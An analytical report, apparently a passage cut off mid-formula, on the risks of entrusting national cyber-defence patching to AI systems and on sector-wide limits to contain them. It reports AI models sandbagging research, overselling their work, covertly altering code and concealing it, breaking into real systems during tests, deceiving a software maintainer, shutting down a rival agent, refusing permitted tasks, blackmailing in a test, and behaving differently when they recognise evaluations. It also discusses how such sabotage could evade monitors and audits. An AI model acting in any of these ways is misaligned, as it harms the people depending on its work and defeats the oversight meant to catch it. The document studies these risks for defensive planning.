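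Hanson's list of what makes agents troublesome is more useful here than his conclusion. According to the literature, agents cause more trouble when they can hide information and actions, when each one is more unusual, and when they can coordinate more easily. One AI system that guards most of a country's hospitals is hard to observe, has few substitutes, and consists of copies that might coordinate easily. The young monarch does well because there are many advisers to choose from, and hiring a cleverer one would be less reassuring if they were all copies of one person.

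### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever seeks power. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't run without people. Workers receive around 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them content. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and voting or boycotts might become less effective. Each loss would make the next harder to prevent, because whoever gained economic power could use it to influence laws and opinion.

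The paper answers two objections. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off. The paper replies that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other tasks to move to, while AI may compete at almost all mental work. The second is that people might notice the trend and agree to stop it, but companies that profited from AI would have the motive and the money to oppose such an effort.

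Another objection is that AI systems that truly served their users would warn them about the drift and help them resist it. Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning individual systems is enough, and Großmann likewise argues that aligned systems can cause harm collectively. Either way, a low-trust programme can't count on such warnings, because it doesn't rely on the system's good faith.

The argument is most useful to a planner as a description of how dependence can grow without a plot. It is a chain of plausible mechanisms rather than a measured trend, and patching software is a small part of any economy. A government can pay a few hundred specialists to stay in practice, which is much easier than preserving the role of human labour in general.

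### Whose leverage it is

So far "leverage" has meant the ability of whoever controls the system, but several parties might.

The AI system itself can use this leverage only if it has aims of its own and enough copies act on them together. It also matters whether the system can release updates or the developer's staff have to do that. Being able to switch the system off helps less than one might expect, because doing so would leave the hospitals unguarded.

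An AI system's developer has leverage even if the system is perfectly obedient. The developer can raise prices, change the terms, withdraw the product or go bankrupt. Contracts, courts and its wish to keep customers restrain it.

Someone who steals a developer's means of controlling a widely deployed system can use it without having to find any customers. The SolarWinds intruders relied on the customers the company already had. A government can get the same control openly, by ordering the developer to change or withdraw the system. In the Claude dispute, both sides had leverage, since Anthropic could set conditions on a tool that the military was using and the government could cut the company off from federal work.

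Different remedies work against different holders of leverage. Better alignment reduces the AI system's leverage but not a thief's, and a thief might even prefer an obedient system. A good contract binds only the developer. A short time to replace the system reduces every holder's leverage, so it is perhaps the most valuable of the four measures to improve.

### A system that guards 60% of hospitals

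Suppose one AI system guards 600 of a country's 1,000 hospitals by installing patches, watching their networks and sorting alerts. Replacing it everywhere takes nine months. Assume that in any month a guarded hospital has a 0.5% chance of an attack that forces it to work without its computers, and an unguarded one has a 5% chance. These two rates are invented, but *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average attack at more than 24 days of disruption and $10 million in costs.

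If the system stops and people replace it at a steady pace, they restore about 67 hospitals a month. The average hospital waits four and a half months, which makes 2,700 unguarded hospital-months in total. The extra attacks number about

2,700 × (5% − 0.5%) ≈ 120,

at a cost of about $1.2 billion.

Now suppose the system guarded only 100 hospitals, and people could still restore 67 a month. They would finish in six weeks, with 75 unguarded hospital-months and three or four extra attacks. Coverage is a sixth of what it was, but the harm is a thirty-sixth. In general, if S is the number of sites and r the number that people can restore each month, the unguarded time is

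S² ÷ 2r.

Doubling the coverage therefore quadruples the harm from a sudden stop, unless the capacity to replace the system grows as well.

Someone who controls the system could demand a concession by threatening to withdraw protection. If the hospitals consider only cost, they should be willing to give up anything worth less than $1.2 billion. The threat is worse if the system can also disable the hospitals' computers through an update. Having all 600 hospitals down at once for 24 days would cost about $6 billion, and the other 400 hospitals could not take in all the patients.

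But after a threat, the hospitals also know they need to replace the system. If it keeps working while they install a replacement, 400 hospitals still depend on it after three months, and the harm it could do by stopping has fallen by more than half. After six months, that harm has fallen by almost 90%. Whoever makes the threat would therefore most want to keep the replacement from starting, and a demand to halt it is probably the one the hospitals should be least willing to accept.

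In a **refusal**, the system or its developer declines to do something and asks for nothing in return. If it refuses all work, this leads to the same 120 extra attacks. If it also withholds records that its successors need, and the pace drops to 50 hospitals a month, the number rises to about 160. A narrower refusal is harder to judge. Suppose the system says a particular update is dangerous and won't install it. It may be right, and a good human engineer would sometimes do the same. If the hospitals make 96% of their decisions on its word alone, they may have nobody who can tell whether the update is dangerous.

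**A silent drop in quality** raises the monthly risk at the guarded hospitals from 0.5% to 0.7%. That adds 1.2 attacks a month, so it would take more than eight years to do as much harm as a complete stop. But even if the hospitals know the normal rate exactly and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they need about 15 months of records for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. By then they have suffered about 18 extra attacks. If they have to learn the normal rate by comparing themselves with the other 400 hospitals, they need more than three years. The nine months of replacement begin only after detection, and somebody still has to persuade 600 hospitals to give up a system that seems to most of them to work well.

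## Judging whether today's systems would or could do this

Knowledge of defences, and leverage over the people who depend on them, do harm only if somebody uses them. The AI system itself can cause this harm only if it has a harmful goal, it can pursue that goal consistently across thousands of jobs that separate instances carry out, and nobody notices in time.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a planner puts the chance that a system wants to sabotage its tasks at 5%, the chance that it could if it wanted to at 30%, and the chance that nobody would notice at 50%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.75%. If a more capable model raises the second figure to 60% and the third to 80%, the risk rises to 2.4%, even though the new model is no more likely to want to sabotage its tasks. Two assessors can easily agree that the risk is low but disagree about which of the three factors keeps it low,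 and so about how long it will stay low.

### The argument in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic (2025) finished a pilot report in October on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The report listed nine routes to catastrophe, starting with "diffuse sandbagging" on AI safety research. A model that researchers relied on heavily could sandbag wherever good work might later leave it with less power. Each lapse would be simple, but a catastrophe would take a great many of them. Anthropic also listed this route first in the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) and in an April update on Claude Mythos Preview.

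Anthropic's usual argument against sabotage is that a model could make only a few unmistakable attempts before people withdrew it or watched it much more closely. That argument works less well for diffuse sandbagging, because no single piece of poor work is unmistakable. Here Anthropic relies more on the number of acts required. A model that misbehaved in many unrelated tasks, always towards the same end, would need a goal that stayed the same across tasks, and audits should have found signs of one.

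The company grades each of its reasons for thinking that diffuse sandbagging won't cause a catastrophe:

| Reason | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is unlikely to want to sandbag often | Strong | Strong |
| Safety research depends little on AI working alone | Moderate | Weak |
| Monitoring would probably catch regular sandbagging | Weak | Weak |
| The model sandbagged clumsily when testers asked it to | Weak | Not listed |
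| Training rewards good work on similar tasks | Not in the public version | Weak |

By February, the case had one strong reason and three weak ones. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives the evidence for the strong one. Simulated scenarios, attempts to look inside the model, monitoring of its early use and outside testing had found no sign of a dangerous, consistent goal. Earlier models had been widely used without any warning signs. When researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, the results were mostly erratic. One model misbehaved only in some settings. Models trained to lie about certain facts admitted it when pressed, and a model with a hidden objective kept confessing to it until researchers trained it intensively not to.

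This is decent evidence that a small accident in training is unlikely to produce a disciplined saboteur. But most of those experiments used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much weaker than current ones. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5, a close relative of the model under assessment, grade the training environments for how far they might encourage power-seeking. No environment it managed to grade scored above 18 out of 100. If Opus 4.5 had a blind spot, its successor could well share it.

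The second reason in the table has probably weakened further. In October 2025 Anthropic thought sandbagging could at most triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, and by February it had raised that limit to quadruple. People still took part in every critical piece of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

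A planner can't apply these ratings directly to a patching programme. The main danger there is a latent flaw in a patch that arrived on time, and a limit on delay doesn't address it. The planner also can't assume the same monitoring. Anthropic says that its automatic monitors miss some of the model's uses inside the company and don't cover outside deployments at all.

### From "very low" to "low"

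The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and said the evidence might still support the old rating.

ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the change to the models' behaviour in deliberately extreme tests and to results from cybersecurity tests. In the extreme tests, Mythos 5 gave misleading impressions of how good its work was and tried to get round restrictions. When several Claude agents had to compete in one workspace, it shut down a rival. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered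 gains in ability.

For most kinds of sabotage, the August report argues that a model bent on harm would try more than once, that some of the attempts would happen where Anthropic was watching, and that the company would notice at least one and then act. Anthropic expressly excludes diffuse sandbagging from this argument. The report separately claims that catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging is "likely to be mitigated", and supports this claim in less than a page, compared with about six pages for the main argument.

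Even that claim covers only misalignment that people already know about or that appears in particular contexts. If a model had an unknown goal that affected all of its work, the report rates the harm as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, and relies mainly on such a goal being very unlikely. A model with that kind of goal is also the most plausible source of thousands of small acts of sabotage towards one end, so the assessment of this risk depends almost entirely on whether the audits can be trusted.

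### Why METR agreed

The model evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the pilot. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unpublished material and accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were much more critical of the August report in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the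 public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed.

Anthropic and METR reach the same verdict, but for diffuse sabotage their reasons matter more. Anthropic's one strong reason is that the model isn't disposed to sandbag, and METR thinks the evidence for that kind of claim is inadequate. METR relies instead on the model's limited capability. But Anthropic classes diffuse sandbagging as low in complexity, so limited capability is weaker evidence against it than against an elaborate plot. It is still some evidence, because keeping up a pattern of subtle faults over thousands of jobs is harder than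 committing any one of them.

Limited capability is also the reason most likely to stop applying. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Less evidence is available for other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", a different danger from poor work on assigned jobs.

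### Break-ins during security tests

Models have misbehaved, and what to expect from them in a large programme depends on why. A system with a lasting aim should pursue it across unrelated tasks, even when doing so lowers its score. If the system is seeking reward, its misconduct should make its results look better. Carelessness should produce harm that brings the system little benefit and that it doesn't try to hide. Real cases can combine these causes.

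In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's set-up had connected the models to the internet. Nine days before that disclosure, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

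Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Another failed to reach its fictional target and compromised a real company's application instead. At one point in its run, the second model identified the account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

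In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was most worried by Mythos 5's recklessness, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

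People disagree about how much of this to blame on the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some continued despite signs that the systems were real while another stopped. Carelessness in pursuit of an assigned task fits all four cases fairly well, and nothing public suggests that they served a common purpose.

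The search for these cases is evidence about whether people would notice sabotage. Anthropic was looking for blatant conduct in its own records, yet its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch that contained the fourth break-in. It found that batch only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. This larger search was a thorough check for models that reached the internet, but it wasn't designed to find sandbagging, and a patch that is slightly worse than it could have been leaves no sign of internet access.

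### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse in a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic notes that this time the testers had given the model internet access deliberately, rather than through a misconfiguration. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and said the model had not escaped its sandbox, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

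The institute later replayed the scenario and described the replay in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real and unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A mistaken belief that the target was fictional therefore can't be the whole explanation.

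Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The case is worrying for anyone planning a patching programme because the model deceived a software maintainer. The simplest reading is still that the model pursued its assigned goal with too little regard for who got hurt, which is closer to reward-seeking than to carelessness. Showing that it had a lasting aim would require further evidence, such as the model working towards the same end in tasks unrelated to attacking anything.

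### Overselling, and sabotage in simulations

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes AIs making misleading claims of success during ordinary work on long, difficult tasks. Reward-seeking explains these claims well. If training rewards work that looks finished, models will learn to make their work look finished, especially when it is hard to check. A patient saboteur, by contrast, would have little reason to exaggerate all the time, since that would draw attention.

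This is only partly reassuring, because a system that oversells its work leaves hidden flaws behind even if it means no harm. But changing what training rewards might at least reduce those flaws.

The closest examples to deliberate sabotage of research come from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe agents that covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the study, says that in one research scenario Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized interventions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. In one run, it made an experiment appear to work without applying the change the experiment was meant to test.

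This is the best evidence here of something more than score-seeking, because an agent that mislabels a transcript to affect a later decision is acting, at least for that run, on an aim beyond its own task. But Lynch and colleagues chose scenarios that brought out failures, and they warn that 20 runs per model can't support a general safety ranking. The study shows that a current model will act covertly under some conditions, but not that the same aim would reappear in a different scenario, let alone in routine patching.

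Other misconduct on real websites looks like plain poor judgement. According to Exame, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to make up examples of how to use web pages, and it sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam. The model's instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept all these reports and still think diffuse sabotage unlikely. An instance that wanted to leave a flaw would have no memory of the other instances' work, so it wouldn't know how many flaws they had left, which parts of the software they had touched, or whether people had already caught one of them. Human conspirators with so little information would struggle to achieve much.

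The goals these models display are also inconsistent. One model stopped its attack when it realized where it was, while others kept going. Mythos 5 condemned in conversation what it did in the institute's test. ITmedia adds that Mythos 5 sometimes refused permitted tasks, or negotiated over their scope, because it thought they might do harm. This looks more like behavior that depends heavily on the situation than like a plan.

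Ordinary incompetence is also the simpler explanation for any particular bad patch, since a planner already expects about 200 honest mistakes in 10,000 fixes. Anthropic also argues that doing a job badly is a poor way for a model to gain influence, because unreliable models get less work and less access. This is a good reason to doubt that a model would sandbag a large share of its jobs, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would make ten deliberately bad fixes in 10,000, which would hardly affect its reputation.

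### Copies that need not communicate

One reply to the objection about memory is that copies of one model already share the same dispositions, which are more useful than messages. Suppose each instance has a one in a thousand chance of leaving a deliberate flaw. Ten thousand instances working separately will then leave about ten flaws, usually between 4 and 16, without knowing about each other. Similarly, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station because each expects the other to think of it. Two copies of the same model should find this easier.

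Instances that rely on shared dispositions to coordinate can't adjust to detections they don't know about, and they can't easily avoid duplicating each other's work. They are therefore better suited to harm that adds up across tasks than to harm that needs three hundred different flaws to fit together. Flaws could still fit together if one combination were so obvious that every instance thought of it unprompted, but a defender would then have a reasonable chance of thinking of it too and could give those components extra review.

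A little evidence comes from Anthropic's test of whether Opus 4 could misbehave rarely enough to escape occasional checks but often enough to misbehave at all. Isolated copies would face roughly the same problem. Without special prompting, the model did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real deployment. It did somewhat better when monitored and unmonitored work were obviously different. These results support the sceptic, but only for a model from the first half of 2025, and Anthropic wasn't confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability.

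A rare disposition to sabotage is also hard to detect by testing. Even if a system committed no sabotage in 3,000 realistic tests, by the rule of three it could still insert up to about ten deliberate flaws in 10,000 fixes.

### When models recognize the test

The limit of ten flaws assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If it recognizes half of the 3,000 tests and behaves well in those because it knows they are tests, only the other 1,500 count as evidence, and the limit rises to 20 flaws. If it recognizes all of them, the clean result is no evidence of how it behaves in unobserved work.

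Anthropic saw warning signs of this as early as 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were good at noticing evaluations. It expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment tests. By the time of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested often affected the model's choices in audits. When the UK AI Security Institute tried newer Claude models in its replayed scenario, they attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they were better trained, or because they were better at guessing that they were being tested, which would also explain why they said so more often. The replay therefore doesn't show how much safer the newer models are.

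An older test has the same problem. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one fictional scenario, and several later models never did in the original evaluation. According to Exame, Anthropic warned that the models' prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results.

The break-ins complicate this picture because the models made the opposite mistake and treated real companies as part of a simulation. A model can behave well in a test because it recognizes the test, but it can also behave badly in the real world because it thinks it is being tested. The evidence suggests that models guess whether they are being tested and act on that guess, which is sometimes wrong.

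Anthropic's monitors check a model's written reasoning, which might reveal what it has guessed. But in simple cases a model may not need to write about its motives, so Anthropic considers monitoring a weak reason for confidence. Training can also make the reasoning less candid. Anthropic acknowledged that its training methods had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and said it had moved away from this in newer models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses the August 2026 report and includes a heading about such reasoning being exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

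### What the lack of a known case is worth

No deployed AI system is publicly known to have deliberately carried out diffuse sabotage. How much this should reassure a planner depends on how likely it is that someone would have found and published such a case.

Suppose the planner initially puts the chance that some widely used system is carrying out diffuse sabotage at 10%. Perfect inspection of all 10,000 fixes would have a 42% chance of noticing 20 extra flaws. If real cases had that same chance of coming to light, hearing of none would lower the planner's estimate to about 6%. Nobody inspects that thoroughly, so a 5% chance of discovery is perhaps more realistic, and hearing of none would then lower the estimate only to about 9.5%.

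The first saboteur would probably not be an expert, which also supports the sceptic's case. Anthropic concedes that a model might decide it couldn't risk being caught, and either do nothing or act unnoticed for many months after release, but thinks such a model is very unlikely to appear without clumsier failures first. Older models were too unreliable to keep a secret across millions of conversations, and people studied them closely without finding a consistent hidden goal. The lack of a known case is therefore quite strong evidence against sabotage by those models.

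The absence of clumsy sabotage so far is weaker evidence about each more capable model, because a system would need the same ability to do difficult work unsupervised as to misbehave without obvious mistakes. Clumsy failures may also be hard to recognize when they come. A model that conceals its changes in a simulation, or deceives a maintainer to finish a task, could be showing an early version of the problem or just seeking reward. Testing whether the misconduct continues when it earns no reward, and whether it serves the same end from one job to the next, would help distinguish the two. A planner can ask the developer for both results before giving the developer's system its first thousand jobs.

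## Setting limits on the programme as a whole

People who can't establish what an AI system wants can still limit how much of a country's defences it writes, sees and guards. Such limits apply to the total, so they keep some of their value when a check on a single job fails. Here are seven, roughly in the order a programme would adopt them:

| Measure | What it works against | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
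| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cap on the share of a sector that one model may guard | Leverage | Some sites get a weaker system | Products from different suppliers fail on the same day |
| Authors and reviewers from different model families | Related flaws | A second supplier, perhaps a worse one | Author and reviewer miss the same planted flaws |
| Limits on what one system may see and store | Knowledge | Less context, so worse fixes | A made-up detail from one job turns up in another |
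| Staged release with tested rollback | Leverage, and flaws that show quickly | Known flaws stay open longer | Practice rollbacks overrun |
| Deep re-inspection of a random share of finished work | Related flaws | Thousands of expert hours | Outsiders find flaws in work that inspectors passed |
| Records that let better tools re-examine old work | Related flaws | One more store of secrets to protect | People can't reproduce an old fix from its record |
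| People and tools in reserve | Leverage | Pay for specialists who are rarely busy | Practice takeovers get slower each year |

### Capping one model's share

A cap works because the harm from a sudden stop grows with the square of the number of sites one system guards. If one system guards 600 hospitals and stops, the result is about 120 extra attacks. If three systems guard 200 each and one stops, the result is about 14 extra attacks. Even if all three stopped at different times, the total would be about 40.

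The same formula gives the size of the cap. If people can restore r hospitals a month and will accept H hospital-months without protection, one system may guard at most

S = √(2rH).

If people can restore 67 hospitals a month and the tolerance is 300 hospital-months, the cap S is 200. If they could restore hospitals four times as fast, the cap could double to 400.

A single hospital can't impose a cap on its whole sector, because a sector-wide cap needs common rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish AI systems that several organizations run under common rules from those that one organization governs alone. Financial regulators have tried to write such rules because most banks depend on a few technology suppliers.

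The European Union decided against strict caps for now in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), reasoning that caps might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. Instead, financial firms must keep a register of all their technology contracts and report new ones at least once a year. Before handing a critical function to a supplier, they must consider how easily they could replace that supplier. They also need a written, tested plan for leaving.

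The register is probably the most useful part for a defensive AI programme, because it lets somebody add up the coverage. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how EU supervisors used these registers to choose the suppliers they would oversee directly. They chose 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

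The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) explains why British regulators supervise the financial system as well as each firm. Even if every bank meets its own requirements, one incident can threaten them all, because they share suppliers and depend on each other. One of its examples is a group of firms that rely on the same AI model when its performance starts to drift. The same reasoning applies to the 10,000 patches, since the programme as a whole can be at risk even if each patch is sound.

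According to the Bank of England, a strong shared supplier can make firms more resilient, but concentration is more dangerous when the supplier is hard to replace and important firms depend on it. This is a reason to tie the cap to the speed of replacement, as the formula does, instead of choosing one percentage for every sector.

Britain's rules require a designated supplier to manage its own supply chain, control changes to its services, prepare for incidents, test itself against severe scenarios and plan for the end of a contract. Banks remain responsible for their own arrangements.

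It is too early to know whether this works. According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), a Bank of England committee began monitoring the risk in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that it could grow without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023. A major cloud outage hit many financial firms in October 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Britain had not yet designated any companies at that point. The first four designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. The regulators still have to evaluate their approach, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

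Direct oversight therefore began nine years after the first monitoring, and an AI system could write 10,000 patches in a small fraction of that time. Earlier in 2026, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The Treasury started with four cloud companies, though it can add others. Hospitals that want a cap soon would have to agree on one themselves, perhaps through a joint buying contract.

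A cap on AI systems requires the register to name each product's underlying model and version, and suppliers to report when they change either.

### Using different models to write and review

A reviewer from the author's own model family is likely to share some of its misunderstandings. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a safety technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The same applies to reviewers. Suppose a model from the author's family misses 15% of flaws in other people's code but 40% of those in the author's. An outside model that misses 25% of both would be the better choice, although it would score worse on a benchmark of published flaws.

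Different models can still miss the same flaw if they rely on the same tests. CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage occurred because a program expected 21 inputs but received 20. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), testing missed the mismatch because all 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input. The first updates sent to customers did too, so none of them made the program look for the missing value.

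A second AI reviewer would have added little by only rerunning those 12 cases. Reviewers need to write their own tests, preferably from a description of the job that the author didn't write. People should repeat the test with planted flaws whenever either model changes, since two developers' models may become more alike if one learns from the other's output.

### Limiting what one system sees and stores

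A system that repairs a hospital's login software needs the code, but not the hospital's name or a list of the machines that still run the old version.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies this idea to the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from five other countries. They recommend sending an AI system the data it needs instead of giving it a standing connection into the plant. They also advise operators to avoid sharing sensitive data with models that outsiders host, especially network diagrams and equipment lists, which stay valuable to attackers for a long time. Pressure and voltage readings normally go out of date quickly, but a model trained on them may retain them for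 much longer.

The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on what operators ask for in their contracts. For a patching programme, the equivalent terms would require the developer to delete an instance's notes after each job, not to train on the records, and to prevent one customer's instances from reading another's files. The drawbacks are that an engineer has to prepare the data for each job, and that some patches will be worse because the system can't see how a program fits into its surroundings.

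The limits can fail without anyone noticing, because a leak between jobs leaves the patches unchanged. One way to look for leaks is to put a harmless invented detail, such as the name of a server that doesn't exist, into the material for one job and watch for it in others. If the name turns up elsewhere, the separation has failed, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

### Releasing in stages

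CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), which builds on the Secure Software Development Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, describes how to keep a bad update from reaching every customer. The maker runs the new version on its own machines, then gives it to a few customers, and widens the release as confidence grows. The maker also needs an emergency stop and a rehearsed way to return to the last good version. If an update goes first to 1% of 600 hospitals and crashes their computers, the maker can halt the release with only six hospitals affected.

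CrowdStrike now releases its configuration updates in stages too, waiting after each stage to check for problems, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also says that the scenario behind the outage can't recur, which is a narrower claim than saying the new process would catch the next mistake.

Staging catches only the faults that appear during the wait. CrowdStrike shipped the code with the missing input in February 2024, and it caused no trouble until a July update tried to use that input. A longer wait therefore does little to catch latent flaws, which are the main worry in diffuse sabotage. A few days are probably enough to catch crashes, and re-inspection is a better way to look for latent flaws.

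Rollback is also harder for security patches than for ordinary updates. Removing a patch reopens the hole it closed, and attackers may have studied the patch to learn where the hole is. CISA mentions switching off some configurations as an alternative to stopping a release. For each important patch, maintainers could work out in advance which feature to disable if they have to withdraw the patch, and rehearse disabling it too.

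### Re-inspecting finished work and keeping the records

In a deep re-inspection, people take a fix that has already passed, write new tests for it and try to break it. They should choose the fixes at random, after the work is finished, so that the system can't know which ones they will examine. If maintainers choose for themselves, they may well pick the fixes that are easiest to check.

CISA advises treating near misses as real incidents. In a patching programme, that would mean investigating the cause of every bad fix that a check catches, instead of just sending it back. CISA also wants these investigations to avoid blaming individuals. That is sensible for employees, who might otherwise hide their mistakes, but when a low-trust system wrote the fix, inspectors need to ask whether it left the flaw on purpose.

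Inspectors may need the developer's records as well as the code. One model is DORA, which requires contracts for critical functions to give financial firms and their regulators unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier.

Good records also let people check old work with tools developed later. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs, with timestamps, and giving the system its own identity, separate from those of human users and other machines. For each of the 10,000 fixes, a useful record would include the model's version, its instructions, the code before and after, the tests and the reviewer's verdict. Independent software should write the record, because the system could leave things out if it wrote its own.

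If 50 flaws remain and next year's tools can find half of them, re-examining everything would leave 25, for little more than the cost of computing and repair work. The prospect of re-examination might also discourage a saboteur, because its flaws would have to pass next year's checks as well as today's. People can test the archive by trying to rebuild and retest a few old fixes from the records alone.

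### Keeping people and tools in reserve

CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control, and training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

A long programme needs to train new experts as well as keep today's in practice. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI takes over the routine work that beginners learn from and so reduces the future supply of people able to check the AI's work. They think practice exercises built with AI could speed up training. A programme could also leave a few hundred of the easy fixes to junior engineers, which would be slower but would train some of its later inspectors.

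In the hospital example, a reserve that doubled the pace of replacement from 67 to 133 hospitals a month would halve the harm from a sudden stop, preventing about 60 attacks that would each cost $10 million. If the chance of such a stop is 1% a year, the reserve is worth about $6 million a year, enough to pay 40 specialists $150,000 each. Only a practice takeover can show whether 40 people could double the pace.

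The programme also needs reserve tools. It could keep a second defensive system installed at a few sites, much as Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative alignment methods ready in case conditions change. Contracts can help with the handover. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps working while the customer moves to another supplier. Such a contract would bind the developer but not the AI system.

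### A budget for the 10,000 fixes

Suppose the planner will tolerate 50 accidental flaws that survive all the checks, plus 10 deliberate ones from any one model that turns out to be a saboteur. The rates in this budget are assumptions, and a real programme would replace them with its own measurements.

At a baseline fault rate of 2%, the fixes contain 200 honest flaws. Suppose the tests and a reviewer from another model family together miss 30% of them, so 60 survive. If people then re-inspect a random share q of the fixes and find 70% of the flaws in that share, the number left is

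60 × (1 − 0.7q).

Setting this equal to 50 gives q = 24%, or about 2,400 fixes. At two hours each, re-inspecting them would take 4,800 hours to remove ten flaws, which makes re-inspection an inefficient filter. Cutting the miss rate of the routine checks from 30% to 25% would remove the same number of flaws without re-inspection.

Re-inspection is much better at finding related flaws. If g surviving flaws have a common cause, the chance that inspectors find none of them is (1 − 0.7q)^g. With q at 24%, this is below 5% for any group of 17 or more. A planner who worried only about groups of 50 or more could re-inspect about 8% of the fixes instead. After finding one flaw, people can search all the fixes for others like it. This approach assumes that inspectors recognize the common cause, and that it doesn't also make them miss every flaw in the group.

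Deliberate flaws may have nothing visible in common, so finding one may not lead to the others. What limits their number is the risk that the model's fault rate will start to look suspicious. A defender who expects an honest rate of 2% but can't rule out 3% might overlook deliberate flaws in 1% of a model's jobs. Suppose half of those get past every check. A model that writes a share c of the 10,000 fixes can then leave

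10,000 × c × 1% × 50% = 50c

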